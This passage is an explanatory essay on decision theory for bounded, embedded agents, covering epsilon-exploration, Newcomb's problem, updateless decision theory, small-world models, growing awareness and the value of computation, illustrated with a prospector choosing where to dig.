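Emmy could collect that evidence by sometimes going right regardless of what she expects. Under a strategy called epsilon-exploration, an agent takes a random action with a small probability, ε (epsilon). If ε is 1% and the agent meets the five-and-ten problem 1,000 times, it will act at random about ten times. In about five of those, it will take the ten and see that it gets ten dollars. An agent ordinarily explores when it expects to learn enough to justify it, but epsilon-exploration makes it explore even when it sees no reason to.

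The agent must not be able to tell when a random action is coming. If it could, it might learn that the ten is worth ten dollars in exploration rounds but still believe that it is worth nothing in all other rounds. To guarantee surprise, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of its next one.

Agents that search for proofs can follow a similar rule, called the chicken rule. If such an agent proves that it will take some action, it takes a different one. A reliable proof system then can't prove which bill the agent will take, because the proof would make its own conclusion false. In an online discussion of the survey, Garrabrant writes that an agent with this rule will, given enough time, correctly prove what each bill is worth. But he warns that the rule depends on the prover deriving what its theorems imply. Otherwise, it might prove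 "I take the five, and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the five", which is enough to restart the loop.

Acting at random also has drawbacks. Garrabrant notes that an agent that explores forever will eventually try things it can't undo, such as shutting itself off. A deeper problem is that doing something at random can have different results from doing it as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft might pay well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single lapse worth punishing. But if the agent's policy is to steal, the interviewer sees this and hires someone else, so the agent gets nothing. An agent that learns from its random thefts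 will wrongly conclude that stealing is profitable.

We can quantify the error using a problem that Garrabrant describes in the same discussion. Two copies of an agent each choose between the five and the ten, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Suppose both normally take the five, and each independently tries the ten 1% of the time. When one copy tries the ten, the other has nearly always taken the five, so the ten earns an average of 10 cents, compared with $4.95 for the five. All the evidence favours the five, but the copies run the same program, and if it normally chose the ten, each would get ten dollars almost every time.

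### Deliberating without predicting

Some philosophers think the mistake is to let Emmy predict her choice while she is making it. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak version, in which a deliberating agent never gives an option a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong version, in which she gives her options no probabilities at all. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong version.

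Both start from the idea that we can measure someone's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it. Spohn argues that this makes no sense for one's own actions. Suppose option *B* is worth 4 more to Emmy than option *A*, and someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does *A*. The net gain of 5 exceeds the 4 she gives up by doing *A*, so she can buy the bet, do *A* and come out ahead. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the odds are the same, but the gain is only 2, and she should refuse. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so it doesn't reveal a probability.

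*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) restates Levi's argument that an agent has no probabilities for her own options while she deliberates. Suppose Emmy did have them, and they matched her betting odds. If she were offered a bet that pays one dollar if she takes the ten-dollar bill, she should be willing to pay any price up to a dollar, because she can buy the bet and then take the bill, which she prefers anyway. She would therefore be certain that she will take the ten. But Levi holds that an option the agent is certain she won't take is no longer open to her. Only the rational option would be left, so the advice to choose rationally could never exclude anything.

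Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that Emmy would buy the bet together with taking the ten. She might refuse the bet on its own, just as a driver stuck behind a slow van might want to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Levi replies that Emmy controls both the bet and the choice at the same moment, so she has no reason to doubt that she will do both. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no meaningful betting odds for her own options, but concludes that bets are a poor measure of belief in such cases and that she can still have beliefs about what she will choose.

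Spohn also argues, more simply, that people choose the option they like best, however likely they think they are to choose it, so these probabilities don't affect the choice. Levi calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Rabinowicz answers that an agent may have good evidence about what she will do, and starting to deliberate gives her no reason to discard it. The probabilities can also save her time, since she needn't think hard about an unattractive option she is unlikely to choose.

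An agent's probabilities for its own acts may also explain why some decisions won't settle. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow, Damascus or Aleppo, and will wait for him there. As he leans toward Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death will be there, which makes Damascus look safer. If he then leans toward Damascus, the same thing happens in reverse. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which the agent repeatedly treats her current inclination as evidence, recalculates the expected utilities and moves toward whichever act looks better. This process requires her to have probabilities for her own acts.

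In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) argues that leaving agents without probabilities for their own choices while they deliberate would damage much of Bayesian theory. Someone who gives herself a 50% chance of choosing red wine at dinner would have to drop that probability when she starts to deliberate, though she has learned nothing new. The gap would also spread to other beliefs. If Hájek's wife will worry exactly when he chooses Iraq over Italy for a holiday, he couldn't have a probability for her worrying while he makes up his mind.

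Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, find such gaps unremarkable. In their example, a detective named Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. They see deliberation as a similar process of updating, and think much of the dispute is about what should count as a degree of belief. One could equally describe Marple as keeping the 75% with a note that it is under review.

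The dispute matters less for Emmy than it first appears to. The expected utility formula uses the probability of each outcome given each option, and Rabinowicz points out that she could have these conditional probabilities without having any for the options themselves. She would then never have to divide by zero. But she would still need some way to arrive at the conditional probabilities. Even if the thesis is true, she could believe that the ten would bring her nothing, and others could predict what she will do.

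### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem shows what can happen when someone predicts your choice. A predictor examines you and then prepares two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if she expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you to take both. She is usually right, and the contents are fixed before you choose. The problem is whether to take only the opaque box or both.

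The two main answers correspond to different ways of supposing that you take an action. In evidential decision theory, you treat the action as evidence about the world. In causal decision theory, you count only what the action would bring about. Everitt and colleagues express the difference in terms of a hidden state *s*, which here is the content of the opaque box:

$$\text{Evidential:}\quad P(o \mid a) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a)$$

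$$\text{Causal:}\quad P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\,P(s)$$

The notation *do*(*a*) means that something sets the action to *a* from outside. The formulas differ only in their last term. Unlike a causal decider, an evidential decider changes her estimate of what is in the box depending on the action she is considering.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. For an evidential decider, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. A causal decider gives the million some probability *q*, which her choice can't affect. For her, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so she takes both. The two theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, because above that threshold taking one box is worth more to the evidential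 decider.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) emphasise that evidential deciders reliably leave with about a million dollars, while causal deciders usually leave with a thousand. A causal decider can answer that the predictor filled the boxes differently for the two groups, and that each person in either group would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 respondents, cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus about which theory describes rational choice.

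Each theory gives advice that is hard to accept in some other case. Everitt and colleagues describe a world in which a parasite makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. Suppose petting a kitten is worth 1, having the parasite is worth −10, and 30% of people who pet kittens have the parasite, compared with 10% of those who don't. For an evidential decider who knows nothing else about her health, petting has an expected value of 1 − 3 = −2 and not petting has an expected value of −1, so she leaves the kitten alone. But petting a kitten doesn't affect whether someone has the parasite, so a causal decider pets it.

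Causal deciders do badly in a problem by Oesterheld and Conitzer, which Oesterheld and colleagues simplified into their adversarial offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one at most. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. At least one box must contain $3, so a buyer who is a causal decider gives one of them at least a 50% chance of holding the money. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so the buyer takes it. But if the seller is right three times in four, the chosen box contains $3 only a quarter of the time, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents, which is worse than buying nothing.

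The causal method solves the original five-and-ten problem. Sjölander explains that to model an intervention, we replace the equation that normally determines a variable with a fixed value. In the universe program, we replace "whatever *A* returns" with 10, and the program returns 10. We never condition on an event of probability zero, so it doesn't matter that the agent was certain not to take the ten. But we have to know which part of the world to replace. In the universe program, the agent's output appears once and is labelled. If a second robot is running the same code, we have to decide whether to replace its output too. Demski and Garrabrant argue that whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the world, and that making that separation is most of the work.

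In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) distinguishes two ways of predicting a choice. A predictor could do better than chance from statistical patterns, such as how people of your age or education tend to choose. Neal argues that you should then take both boxes, since your thinking now doesn't affect your age or education. But near-perfect prediction, he argues, would require simulating your thoughts. If the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, the simulated person's experience would be just like yours, so you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation. If you were, choosing only one box would cause the predictor to fill it, so even a causal decider should take only one.

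This doesn't settle every case, because the simulated person must care how much money the real one receives, and many predictors are between a table of statistics and a full simulation. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that you control exact copies completely and less similar agents to a lesser degree, but they don't know how quickly the control should decrease as the agents become less similar.

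### Recognising such a decision

Most decisions, like the one about the umbrella, involve none of this. Emmy should be more careful when someone has predicted her choice and acted on the prediction. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is common, since employers judge whether applicants are trustworthy and spouses judge whether their partners will be faithful. If the stakes are high enough, these judgements can matter even when they are only slightly better than chance. Software is more exposed to prediction than people are, because others may be able to read its code. Emmy should apply Neal's distinction and ask whether the predictor relied on facts about her that are already fixed or on the way she is reasoning now.

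Another sign is that copies of her are choosing too. Suppose a hundred delivery vans run the same route-planning program, and each calculates that a bridge is the fastest way across a river because the bridge is usually empty at that hour. All hundred then drive to the bridge. A planner that changes one van's route and leaves the other ninety-nine unchanged will misjudge every route, because the same calculation determines all hundred routes.

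The easiest sign to miss is that Emmy's estimate of an option depends on her forecast of her own conduct. She can check for this by imagining that someone else set the action for her while she was working perfectly. If the right-hand path now looks fine, she had been estimating the effects of a cosmic ray rather than those of the path. This check applies only to the choice she is making now. Levi agrees that an agent can predict her later choices as she would predict anyone else's. If Emmy is deciding whether to pay for a year at a gym and she has stopped going after a month every time before, that history is ordinary evidence about what she will get for her money.

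## Setting up the decision from current beliefs

An agent that can't compare every option, and may not have a single true hypothesis, still has to act. Take a prospector who has supplies for 100 days and three sites where he could dig for gold. Sites of this kind yield 10 grams a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of them yield between 7 and 13 grams. He has a rough estimate for each of his three sites and some idea of how far off it could be:

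| Site | Estimated yield (grams per day) | Error of the estimate (grams per day) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 |
| B | 14 | 3 |
| C | 19 | 6 |

The errors are also standard deviations, so an estimate like C's comes within 6 grams of the true yield about two thirds of the time. The prospector can learn more by studying rock samples or digging test pits, but he doesn't mine on the days he spends doing either.

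He has to weigh the costs and benefits using his current beliefs, which include the last column of the table as well as the estimates. He can't follow a rule like "dig wherever there is in fact the most gold", because he doesn't know which site that is. Trying to follow it can also lead him to a dangerous choice. Suppose he had to choose between two old mine shafts and an open pit. He knows that one shaft yields 30 grams a day and that the other will collapse on him, but he can't tell them apart. The pit safely yields 12. One of the shafts is certainly the best option, so someone determined to do what is in fact best would rule out the pit, the only choice that doesn't risk his life.

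He also can't get around his own beliefs by taking better advice. He can follow a geologist's recommendation only if he already thinks the geologist is reliable. Demski and Garrabrant write that embedded agents "don't have the luxury of stepping outside of the universe" to work out how to think.

His beliefs may still be poor, and he may have reason to improve them. If he believes that his highest estimates usually turn out too high, he already has a reason to correct the three figures before he compares them. If he thinks a test pit would probably change his mind, he has a reason to dig one. Facts he doesn't have yet will matter later, when he checks how far off he was.

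### A game that punishes current beliefs

An agent that relies on its current beliefs can do worse when someone else can predict how it will act on them. Demski and Garrabrant show this with a card game. Alice draws a card at random, either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then names a probability *p* that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants *p* to be small. Bob minimizes his own expected loss by naming the probability he believes. They play only once, and Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

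Alice draws Low. If she shows the card, Bob names 0 and she loses nothing, so her current beliefs favour showing it. But if she is the sort of player who shows Low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is High:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Hide every card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

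Before the draw, she would like to commit to hiding every card. Once she sees the Low card, keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents, and its only benefit is a smaller loss in a situation she now knows she isn't in.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends hiding the card anyway. An updateless agent does whatever it would have committed to before making the observation. Demski and Garrabrant add that the card game is equivalent to a problem called counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you a much larger sum, but only if you are someone who would pay on tails.

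*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* explains that an updateless agent can still let a later action depend on later information whenever its original beliefs favour doing so. For example, an updateless prospector could leave a site after a disappointing test pit, but his earlier beliefs would have settled how he responds to the pit.

Demski and Garrabrant call the theory elegant, but they say it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Alice could, because the game has only two cards and a few rules. A bounded, embedded agent keeps thinking of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions. If the prospector has never heard of swindlers who plant gold in rock samples, his earlier self has no policy for dealing with one.

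*Against dynamic consistency* more directly defends deciding from present information. When people carry out an intention, usually either they have learned nothing relevant since they formed it, or forming it already fixed what they would do. But someone who has learned something important and still has a choice has no obligation to decide as her earlier self would have wished.

Despite that defence, Alice still loses an extra 25 cents per game on average if Bob knows that she decides this way. But she can avoid the loss without being updateless if she knows about the game in advance, because committing is the better choice given her beliefs before the draw. She could ask the dealer to seal the card in an envelope as soon as she has looked at it. The real disagreement is about commitments that an agent never made, because it couldn't or because it didn't think of them in time. None of this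 affects the prospector, since nobody placed the gold according to a forecast of where he would dig.

### A model small enough to use

The prospector's table leaves out nearly everything about his life, though in principle expected utility theory covers his whole life. Savage, who proved the version of the theory that doesn't take probabilities as given, imagined a person making one grand decision about how to live. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes Savage calling this picture "highly unrealistic". Savage hoped that the separate problems people actually face work like smaller versions of the grand decision. He called such a problem a small world, and derived it from a larger world by ignoring some distinctions between states.

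According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage explained the limits of his theory with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" is good advice in a small world, where you can always think through what might happen. In a large world, you sometimes have to cross a bridge when you come to it.

Savage was not satisfied with his own account of when a small world is good enough, because nobody could check it without taking the grand world much too seriously. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions that are sufficient. Let *v* be the utility of what the model includes and *w* the utility of what it leaves out. The total utility must have the form

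$$U = v + w + k\,v\,w$$

where *k* is a constant and 1 + *kw* is always positive. The events the model includes must also be statistically independent of the ones it omits. Taking averages then gives

$$E[U] = E[v]\,\bigl(1 + k\,E[w]\bigr) + E[w]$$

Since the bracketed term is positive, any choice that raises the average of *v* also raises the average of *U*. The best choice in the small model is therefore part of the best overall plan.

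The prospector can probably leave out the price of his house in town, which has nothing to do with where the gold is. He does need to include the rain if a wet month would flood site C but not site A. Grant and Quiggin state their conditions from the viewpoint of someone who is aware of everything, so the prospector can't check them for factors he has never thought of. But he can check each factor he knows about by asking if it would change his ranking of the sites.

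The prospector has to decide how much detail to include in his model. Herbert Simon suggested that people with limited time "satisfice", or take an option that is good enough. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, argues that this idea applies better to the choice of a model. You settle for a model that is good enough, then find the best option within it. Where the model stops, you use an estimate in place of the missing analysis. Chess programs do this when they look some moves ahead and score each resulting position. The prospector might estimate the value of having 40 days of supplies left after a poor start, without planning those 40 days.

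Hammond treats the model as temporary. After each decision, the agent discards the possibilities that are no longer open, uses the freed capacity to add detail to the rest, and then makes the next decision.

### Listing the options

Choosing perfectly within a poor model can be fatal. Hammond retells the story of Odysseus and the Sirens as a series of growing models. The first sailors saw two options, a short route past the Sirens' island and a long detour. They took the short route to get home earlier, and the Sirens' singing lured them to their deaths. A sailor who knew about the singing would take the detour. The sorceress Circe then told Odysseus about options that weren't in either model. The crew could block their ears with wax and take the short route safely, and Odysseus could listen if they tied him to the mast first.

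The prospector's list should therefore include more than "dig at A", "dig at B" and "dig at C". He can study samples, dig test pits, or wait a few days for someone who knows the area. He can also start at one site and plan to move if it disappoints. Hammond gives a similar example about deepening a village well. The planners begin by comparing costs and benefits, then realise that the deeper well might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. They can now also consider paying for a groundwater survey before deciding. Choosing whether to do the first cost-benefit analysis was also a decision.

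An agent should give extra value to options that keep other options open. Hammond cites a 1974 argument by Arrow and Fisher that building too little on undeveloped land can be corrected later, but building too much may be permanent. Similarly, the prospector might get a good price for his mule at site C, but without it he couldn't move his equipment to another site.

### Leaving room for what isn't on the list

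Even a long list may be missing something, and Modica models an agent who suspects this. The agent compares having an outcome outright with following a plan that seems to lead to it in every state the agent has thought of. The agent prefers to have a good outcome outright, because something unlisted could spoil the plan, but prefers the plan when the outcome is bad, because something unlisted could improve matters. A number between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent trusts the model.

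Suppose the prospector's utility is proportional to the gold he gets, and his point of indifference is 200 grams, meaning that he values 200 grams outright the same as a plan that seems certain to bring 200 grams. If his trust is 0.9, a plan that seems certain to bring 1,000 grams is worth 200 + 0.9 × 800 = 920 grams to him. He would get the same figure by giving unlisted events a probability of 10% and an average value of 200 grams. So to allow for unforeseen events, he has to estimate their value as well as their probability. His past plans are a reasonable guide to both, since he can check how often unforeseen events upset them, and how badly.

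He also needs a way to use the reserve when he does think of something new. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes setting aside an event for whatever the agent doesn't yet understand, and dividing it up with each discovery. A well-known proposal by Karni and Vierø, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. If *E* and *F* are two of them, then

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(E)}{P_{\text{new}}(F)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(E)}{P_{\text{old}}(F)}$$

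Suppose the prospector gives a 60% chance to a rich seam at site C, 30% to a poor one and 10% to anything else. He then hears that earlier miners may have emptied the seam. If he gives that a 20% chance and keeps 5% for anything else, he has 75% left for the two original possibilities. Keeping their ratio at two to one, he gives 50% to the rich seam and 25% to the poor one.

Sometimes the ratio should change. Suppose he learns instead that pyrite, a mineral that looks like gold, is common in the area. He had favoured the rich seam because his samples glittered. The glitter is now weaker evidence, so the rich seam should lose more of its probability than the poor one. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) proposes a model of growing awareness that departs from reverse Bayesianism by letting such ratios change. *Unforeseen Evidence* generalises reverse Bayesianism by adding an ordinary update on evidence,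 so the ratios stay fixed when that update has no effect.

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) also allows an agent to revise its reserve, the probability of meeting something new, after it meets something familiar. After three weeks of the same grey rock, the prospector might reasonably lower his 5%.

Hammond objects that some of this work still assumes a space of all conceivable states, which no real agent could write down. He lets the set of possibilities grow in ways the agent can't describe beforehand, and has the agent assign a single estimated value to everything outside the model. He admits that nothing in Bayesian rationality guarantees these estimates are well founded, but the same is true of an agent's probabilities and utilities.

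### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

The prospector should also decide, before he starts digging, which results would make him stop trusting his figures. If he waits until he has the results, he may explain them away. At site A, a true yield below 9 grams would be more than three errors below the estimate, which should happen less than once in 500 cases. If he digs there long enough to average out daily luck and still gets less than 9 grams, he should suspect that the estimate or its stated error was wrong. At site C, a yield of 10 grams would be disappointing but not suspicious, because it is only one and a half errors below the estimate.

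Bayes' rule alone doesn't provide this warning. After 52 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the agent with two false hypotheses was almost certain that the coin landed heads 75% of the time. But a coin with that bias would produce 52 or fewer heads in less than one in 100,000 runs of 100 tosses, and the other hypothesis fits the data even worse. A simple test chosen in advance would have rejected both.

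*Just-in-time Bayesianism* turns this into a general method. The agent starts with a few hypotheses and updates them as usual. If the hypotheses stop predicting well, it searches for more and recomputes its beliefs from all its past evidence. The name comes from just-in-time compilation, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Suppose the coin agent now considers that the coin might be fair and gives that hypothesis an initial probability of 1%. The 100 tosses are nearly 200,000 times more likely with a fair coin than with the heads-biased one, so after recomputing, the agent is more than 99.9% confident that the coin is fair.

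The method also lets an agent ignore unlikely possibilities at first and consider them later. Someone who at first ignores the chance of a world war can start considering it as tensions rise. *Just-in-time Bayesianism* says this works if the probability rises gradually before the event. The sailors who passed the Sirens had no such warning, and by the time their model failed, they couldn't act on a better one.

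The essay also concedes that it doesn't explain where new hypotheses come from, and that Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much initial probability they should get. A bad new hypothesis can also persist because it leads the agent to avoid the experiences that would correct it. In one of the essay's examples, a man is bitten by a dog and stops believing that dogs are safe. He now estimates the risk of a bite at 2/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dogs he has met. After eight dogs, the risk is 20%. To halve it, he would have to meet ten more dogs without being bitten, but at 20% each he expects about two bites. So he avoids dogs and never finds out that he was wrong.

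### Learning without an end

Under just-in-time Bayesianism, an agent only occasionally has to repair its beliefs, but some researchers think that a small agent should expect to revise them forever. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the big world hypothesis of Javed and Sutton, which holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't store everything it might need, so it has to keep choosing what to remember and forget. The opposing view is that as neural networks grow and train on more varied data, they converge on the same description of reality. If so, a large enough agent could learn in advance and then act well in the real world without further training.

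Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, look for a goal that an agent can pursue well only if it never stops learning. They call it interactivity, and define it as

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the agent's future behaviour, either from nothing or with its past behaviour as input. The difference is large only when the behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. Nobody can compute *K* in general, so they substitute prediction errors. They take the error that a predictor would make if it stopped learning now and subtract the error it makes if it continues. They prove that an agent seeking to maximise this difference is limited by its size and does worse than it could if it stops learning.

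To test learning methods, Lewandowski and colleagues removed the outside environment and had each agent observe only its own actions. A linear predictor forecast those actions, while a deep neural network chose them to keep interactivity high. They compared a linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, with a nonlinear one, which is standard in machine learning. The nonlinear network's performance collapsed, and its actions had no predictable pattern. The linear network sustained its performance by producing a wave that changed over time. Making it wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

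The experiment is good evidence that a standard network can lose the ability to keep adapting, but weaker evidence that agents in general need that ability, because the experiment's goal of interactivity rewards continual learning. If the predictor stops learning, its two errors become equal and interactivity falls to zero. An agent that wants gold instead may do well with beliefs that have settled.

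The prospector's beliefs should settle if the yield is stable, but keep adjusting if it can change. Suppose he pans 12 grams a day from a river for 50 days, until a flood moves the gold and the yield drops to 6. Ten days later, his average over all 60 days is still 11 grams. If he had instead moved his estimate a tenth of the way toward each day's result, it would be down to about 8.1. On a hillside where the gold stays put, the same method would waste good data, because his estimate would keep shifting with the luck of the last few days.

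## How long to think before acting

A prospector with supplies for 100 days uses them up whether he digs or studies rock samples. A day of digging is worth about 12 grams of gold to him, so he gives up about that much for each day he spends studying. If he studied for all 100 days, he might learn exactly where to dig but have no time left to do it, and if he didn't study at all, he might spend all 100 days digging at the wrong site.

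The ordinary expected utility rule doesn't help a bounded agent much in deciding how long to think. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate which turn is better and then take it. Calculating ends in one of the two turns anyway, so if it takes any time or effort, simply taking the better turn is better than calculating first. An agent who already knew which turn was better would therefore never calculate, but one who doesn't know has to treat calculation as another action that takes time or effort and has an uncertain benefit.

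Savage raised the problem in 1967 with a bet like the earlier one on a digit of π, where computing the digit could cost more than the prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked whether his theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that doing so would lead to paradox.

### The value of a computation

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I rationality is maximising expected utility. Type II rationality, as quoted from Good in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In chess, two type I players who cared only about winning would already know how perfect play ends, so one would resign or they would agree to a draw before making a move. A type II player with a minute on the clock would examine some moves,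 skip others and stop when looking further wasn't worth the time.

Good proposed controlling a chess program this way in 1968. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, note that J. E. Matheson independently made the same general point that year, that one can choose computations by how much they should improve the decision. In the 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a quantity that a program can estimate while it runs. In its simplest form, the value of a computation *c* is

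$$VOC(c) = E\Bigl[\max_a EU_{\text{after } c}(a)\Bigr] - \max_a EU_{\text{now}}(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is what the agent expects its best option to be worth once it has done the computation. The second is what its best option is worth now. If the computation can't change which option looks best, the two terms are equal and the agent gains nothing from the time it spends computing.

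Suppose the prospector thinks a first day of study has a 0.2 chance of leading him to a site that yields 1 gram a day more than his present choice. A second day has only a 0.1 chance, because he examines the most informative samples first.

| | Chance of a better choice | Days left to dig | Expected gain | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of study | 0.2 | 99 | 19.8 g | 12 g | +7.8 g |
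| Second day of study | 0.1 | 98 | 9.8 g | 12 g | −2.2 g |

He should study for one day and then dig, even if he is still unsure which site is best. How long he should study depends on how long he will use the result. With 50 days of supplies, the first day of study would bring an expected 9.8 grams, which isn't enough to justify it. The first day is worthwhile only if he starts with more than 61 days of supplies.

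The 0.2 and the 0.1 are beliefs about his own thinking, and he can estimate them from his record. If he studied samples before each of ten earlier digs and changed his mind twice, 0.2 is a fair guess.

The size of the gap between options also matters. Let α be the value of the agent's present favourite, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability density of what it might think a rival is worth after studying it. The expected gain from studying the rival, before subtracting the cost, is

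$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x - \alpha)\,dx$$

The integral starts at α because a rival that still looks worse than the favourite leaves the choice unchanged. Suppose a day of study would typically move the prospector's estimate of a rival site's daily yield by 2 grams either way, following a bell curve. If the rival now looks 1 gram a day worse than his favourite, studying it should gain him about 39 grams over the remaining 99 days. If it looks 4 grams a day worse, the gain should be under 2 grams. He is equally ignorant about the rival in both cases, but a day's study could plausibly change where he digs only in the first.

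The integral comes from Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper from around 1990 that used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program repeatedly performs the computation with the highest net value, and makes its move when no computation has positive net value. Russell matched it against alpha-beta search, a standard method that examines moves to a fixed depth and skips those that can't matter. Both programs used the same formula to score positions. Against a search six moves deep, Russell's program won six games of eight and examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and counts of positions leave out the time a program spends choosing what to examine, though a sixtyfold difference leaves a lot of room for that overhead.

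What an agent should think about can depend on an option that needs no thought at all. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. A long shot is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, with equal chances. A steady option is worth either 0.25 or 1.75. A fallback has a known value. The agent can pay 0.2 to find out exactly what either uncertain option is worth. Working through every order of checking gives these net gains, compared with choosing at once:

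| Value of the fallback | Check the long shot first | Check the steady option first |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Bad news about the steady option is immediately useful if the agent has a decent fallback, because it can switch to that. If the fallback is terrible, the agent needs a second check to find anything better.

### When two steps pay only together

The prospector's calculation covered only the next day, which can make him stop too early. Suppose he could run two chemical tests on ore from a rival site, each taking a day. He would switch only if both gave good results, and the rival would then be worth 2 grams a day more than his favourite. Each test has an even chance of a good result.

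The first test alone can't change his mind, so its one-step value is −12 grams. But he can plan to run the second test only if the first goes well. This plan has a one-quarter chance of gaining 2 grams a day for 98 days, an expected gain of 49 grams. The first test loses him 12 grams, and half the time the second loses him another 12, for an average loss of 18. The plan's expected net gain is therefore 31 grams, but someone who looks only one step ahead would never start it.

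Hay and colleagues prove that the best possible policy continues thinking whenever the one-step rule does, so the rule may stop too soon but never too late. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already called the one-step assumption "untenable in general", though their Othello program relied on it and soundly beat alpha-beta search. The rule is exact when each computation brings less benefit than the one before, as with the prospector's two days of study.

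In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) measured how much an agent loses by stopping early. In their test, an agent predicts which of two outcomes will occur, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Before answering, it can give up some of its score to see up to 29 pieces of evidence, each favouring one outcome or the other. An agent using the one-step rule never looks at more than one piece, because a second could at most produce a tie, which by itself can't improve the answer.

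The true value of thinking lies between the value of one more step and the value of knowing everything, both of which are easier to calculate. Callaway and colleagues' alternative is a program that learns from practice how to weight these two values and the penalty for thinking. When gathering more than one piece of evidence was worthwhile, it scored 20.3% higher on average than the one-step rule. Its score was never more than 5.2% below that of the perfect policy, which can be computed for a problem this small.

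A longer view may seem to justify thinking without end, and Hay and colleagues show that this worry is partly right. In their example, one option succeeds half the time, and another is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each simulation slightly reduces its final payoff. Its best next step depends only on the difference between the numbers of simulated successes and failures. If another simulation is worthwhile when the difference is zero, it is worthwhile every time the difference returns to zero, because the earlier reductions cannot be recovered. An unlucky agent can therefore lose more by deliberating than the decision was ever worth, without making a mistake at any point.

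Such runs are rare. Hay and colleagues also prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing every site's true yield would gain the prospector 300 grams, and each day of study costs him 12, the best plan has him study for at most 25 days on average.

They also applied the theory to the board game Go, where programs choose moves by simulating thousands of random games. Their program stopped when the estimated value of simulating another game fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. Thinking longer about one move therefore left fewer simulations for later ones. With about 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games on a small board against a leading method called UCT. Its advantage shrank with very few or very many simulations.

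### Deciding how long to decide

The prospector also needs time to work out whether a day of study is worth it. He could first ask whether that calculation is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, treats this regress as a serious objection to type II rationality. If an agent chooses actions imperfectly because choosing well takes time and effort, it seems inconsistent to assume that it chooses perfectly how long to think.

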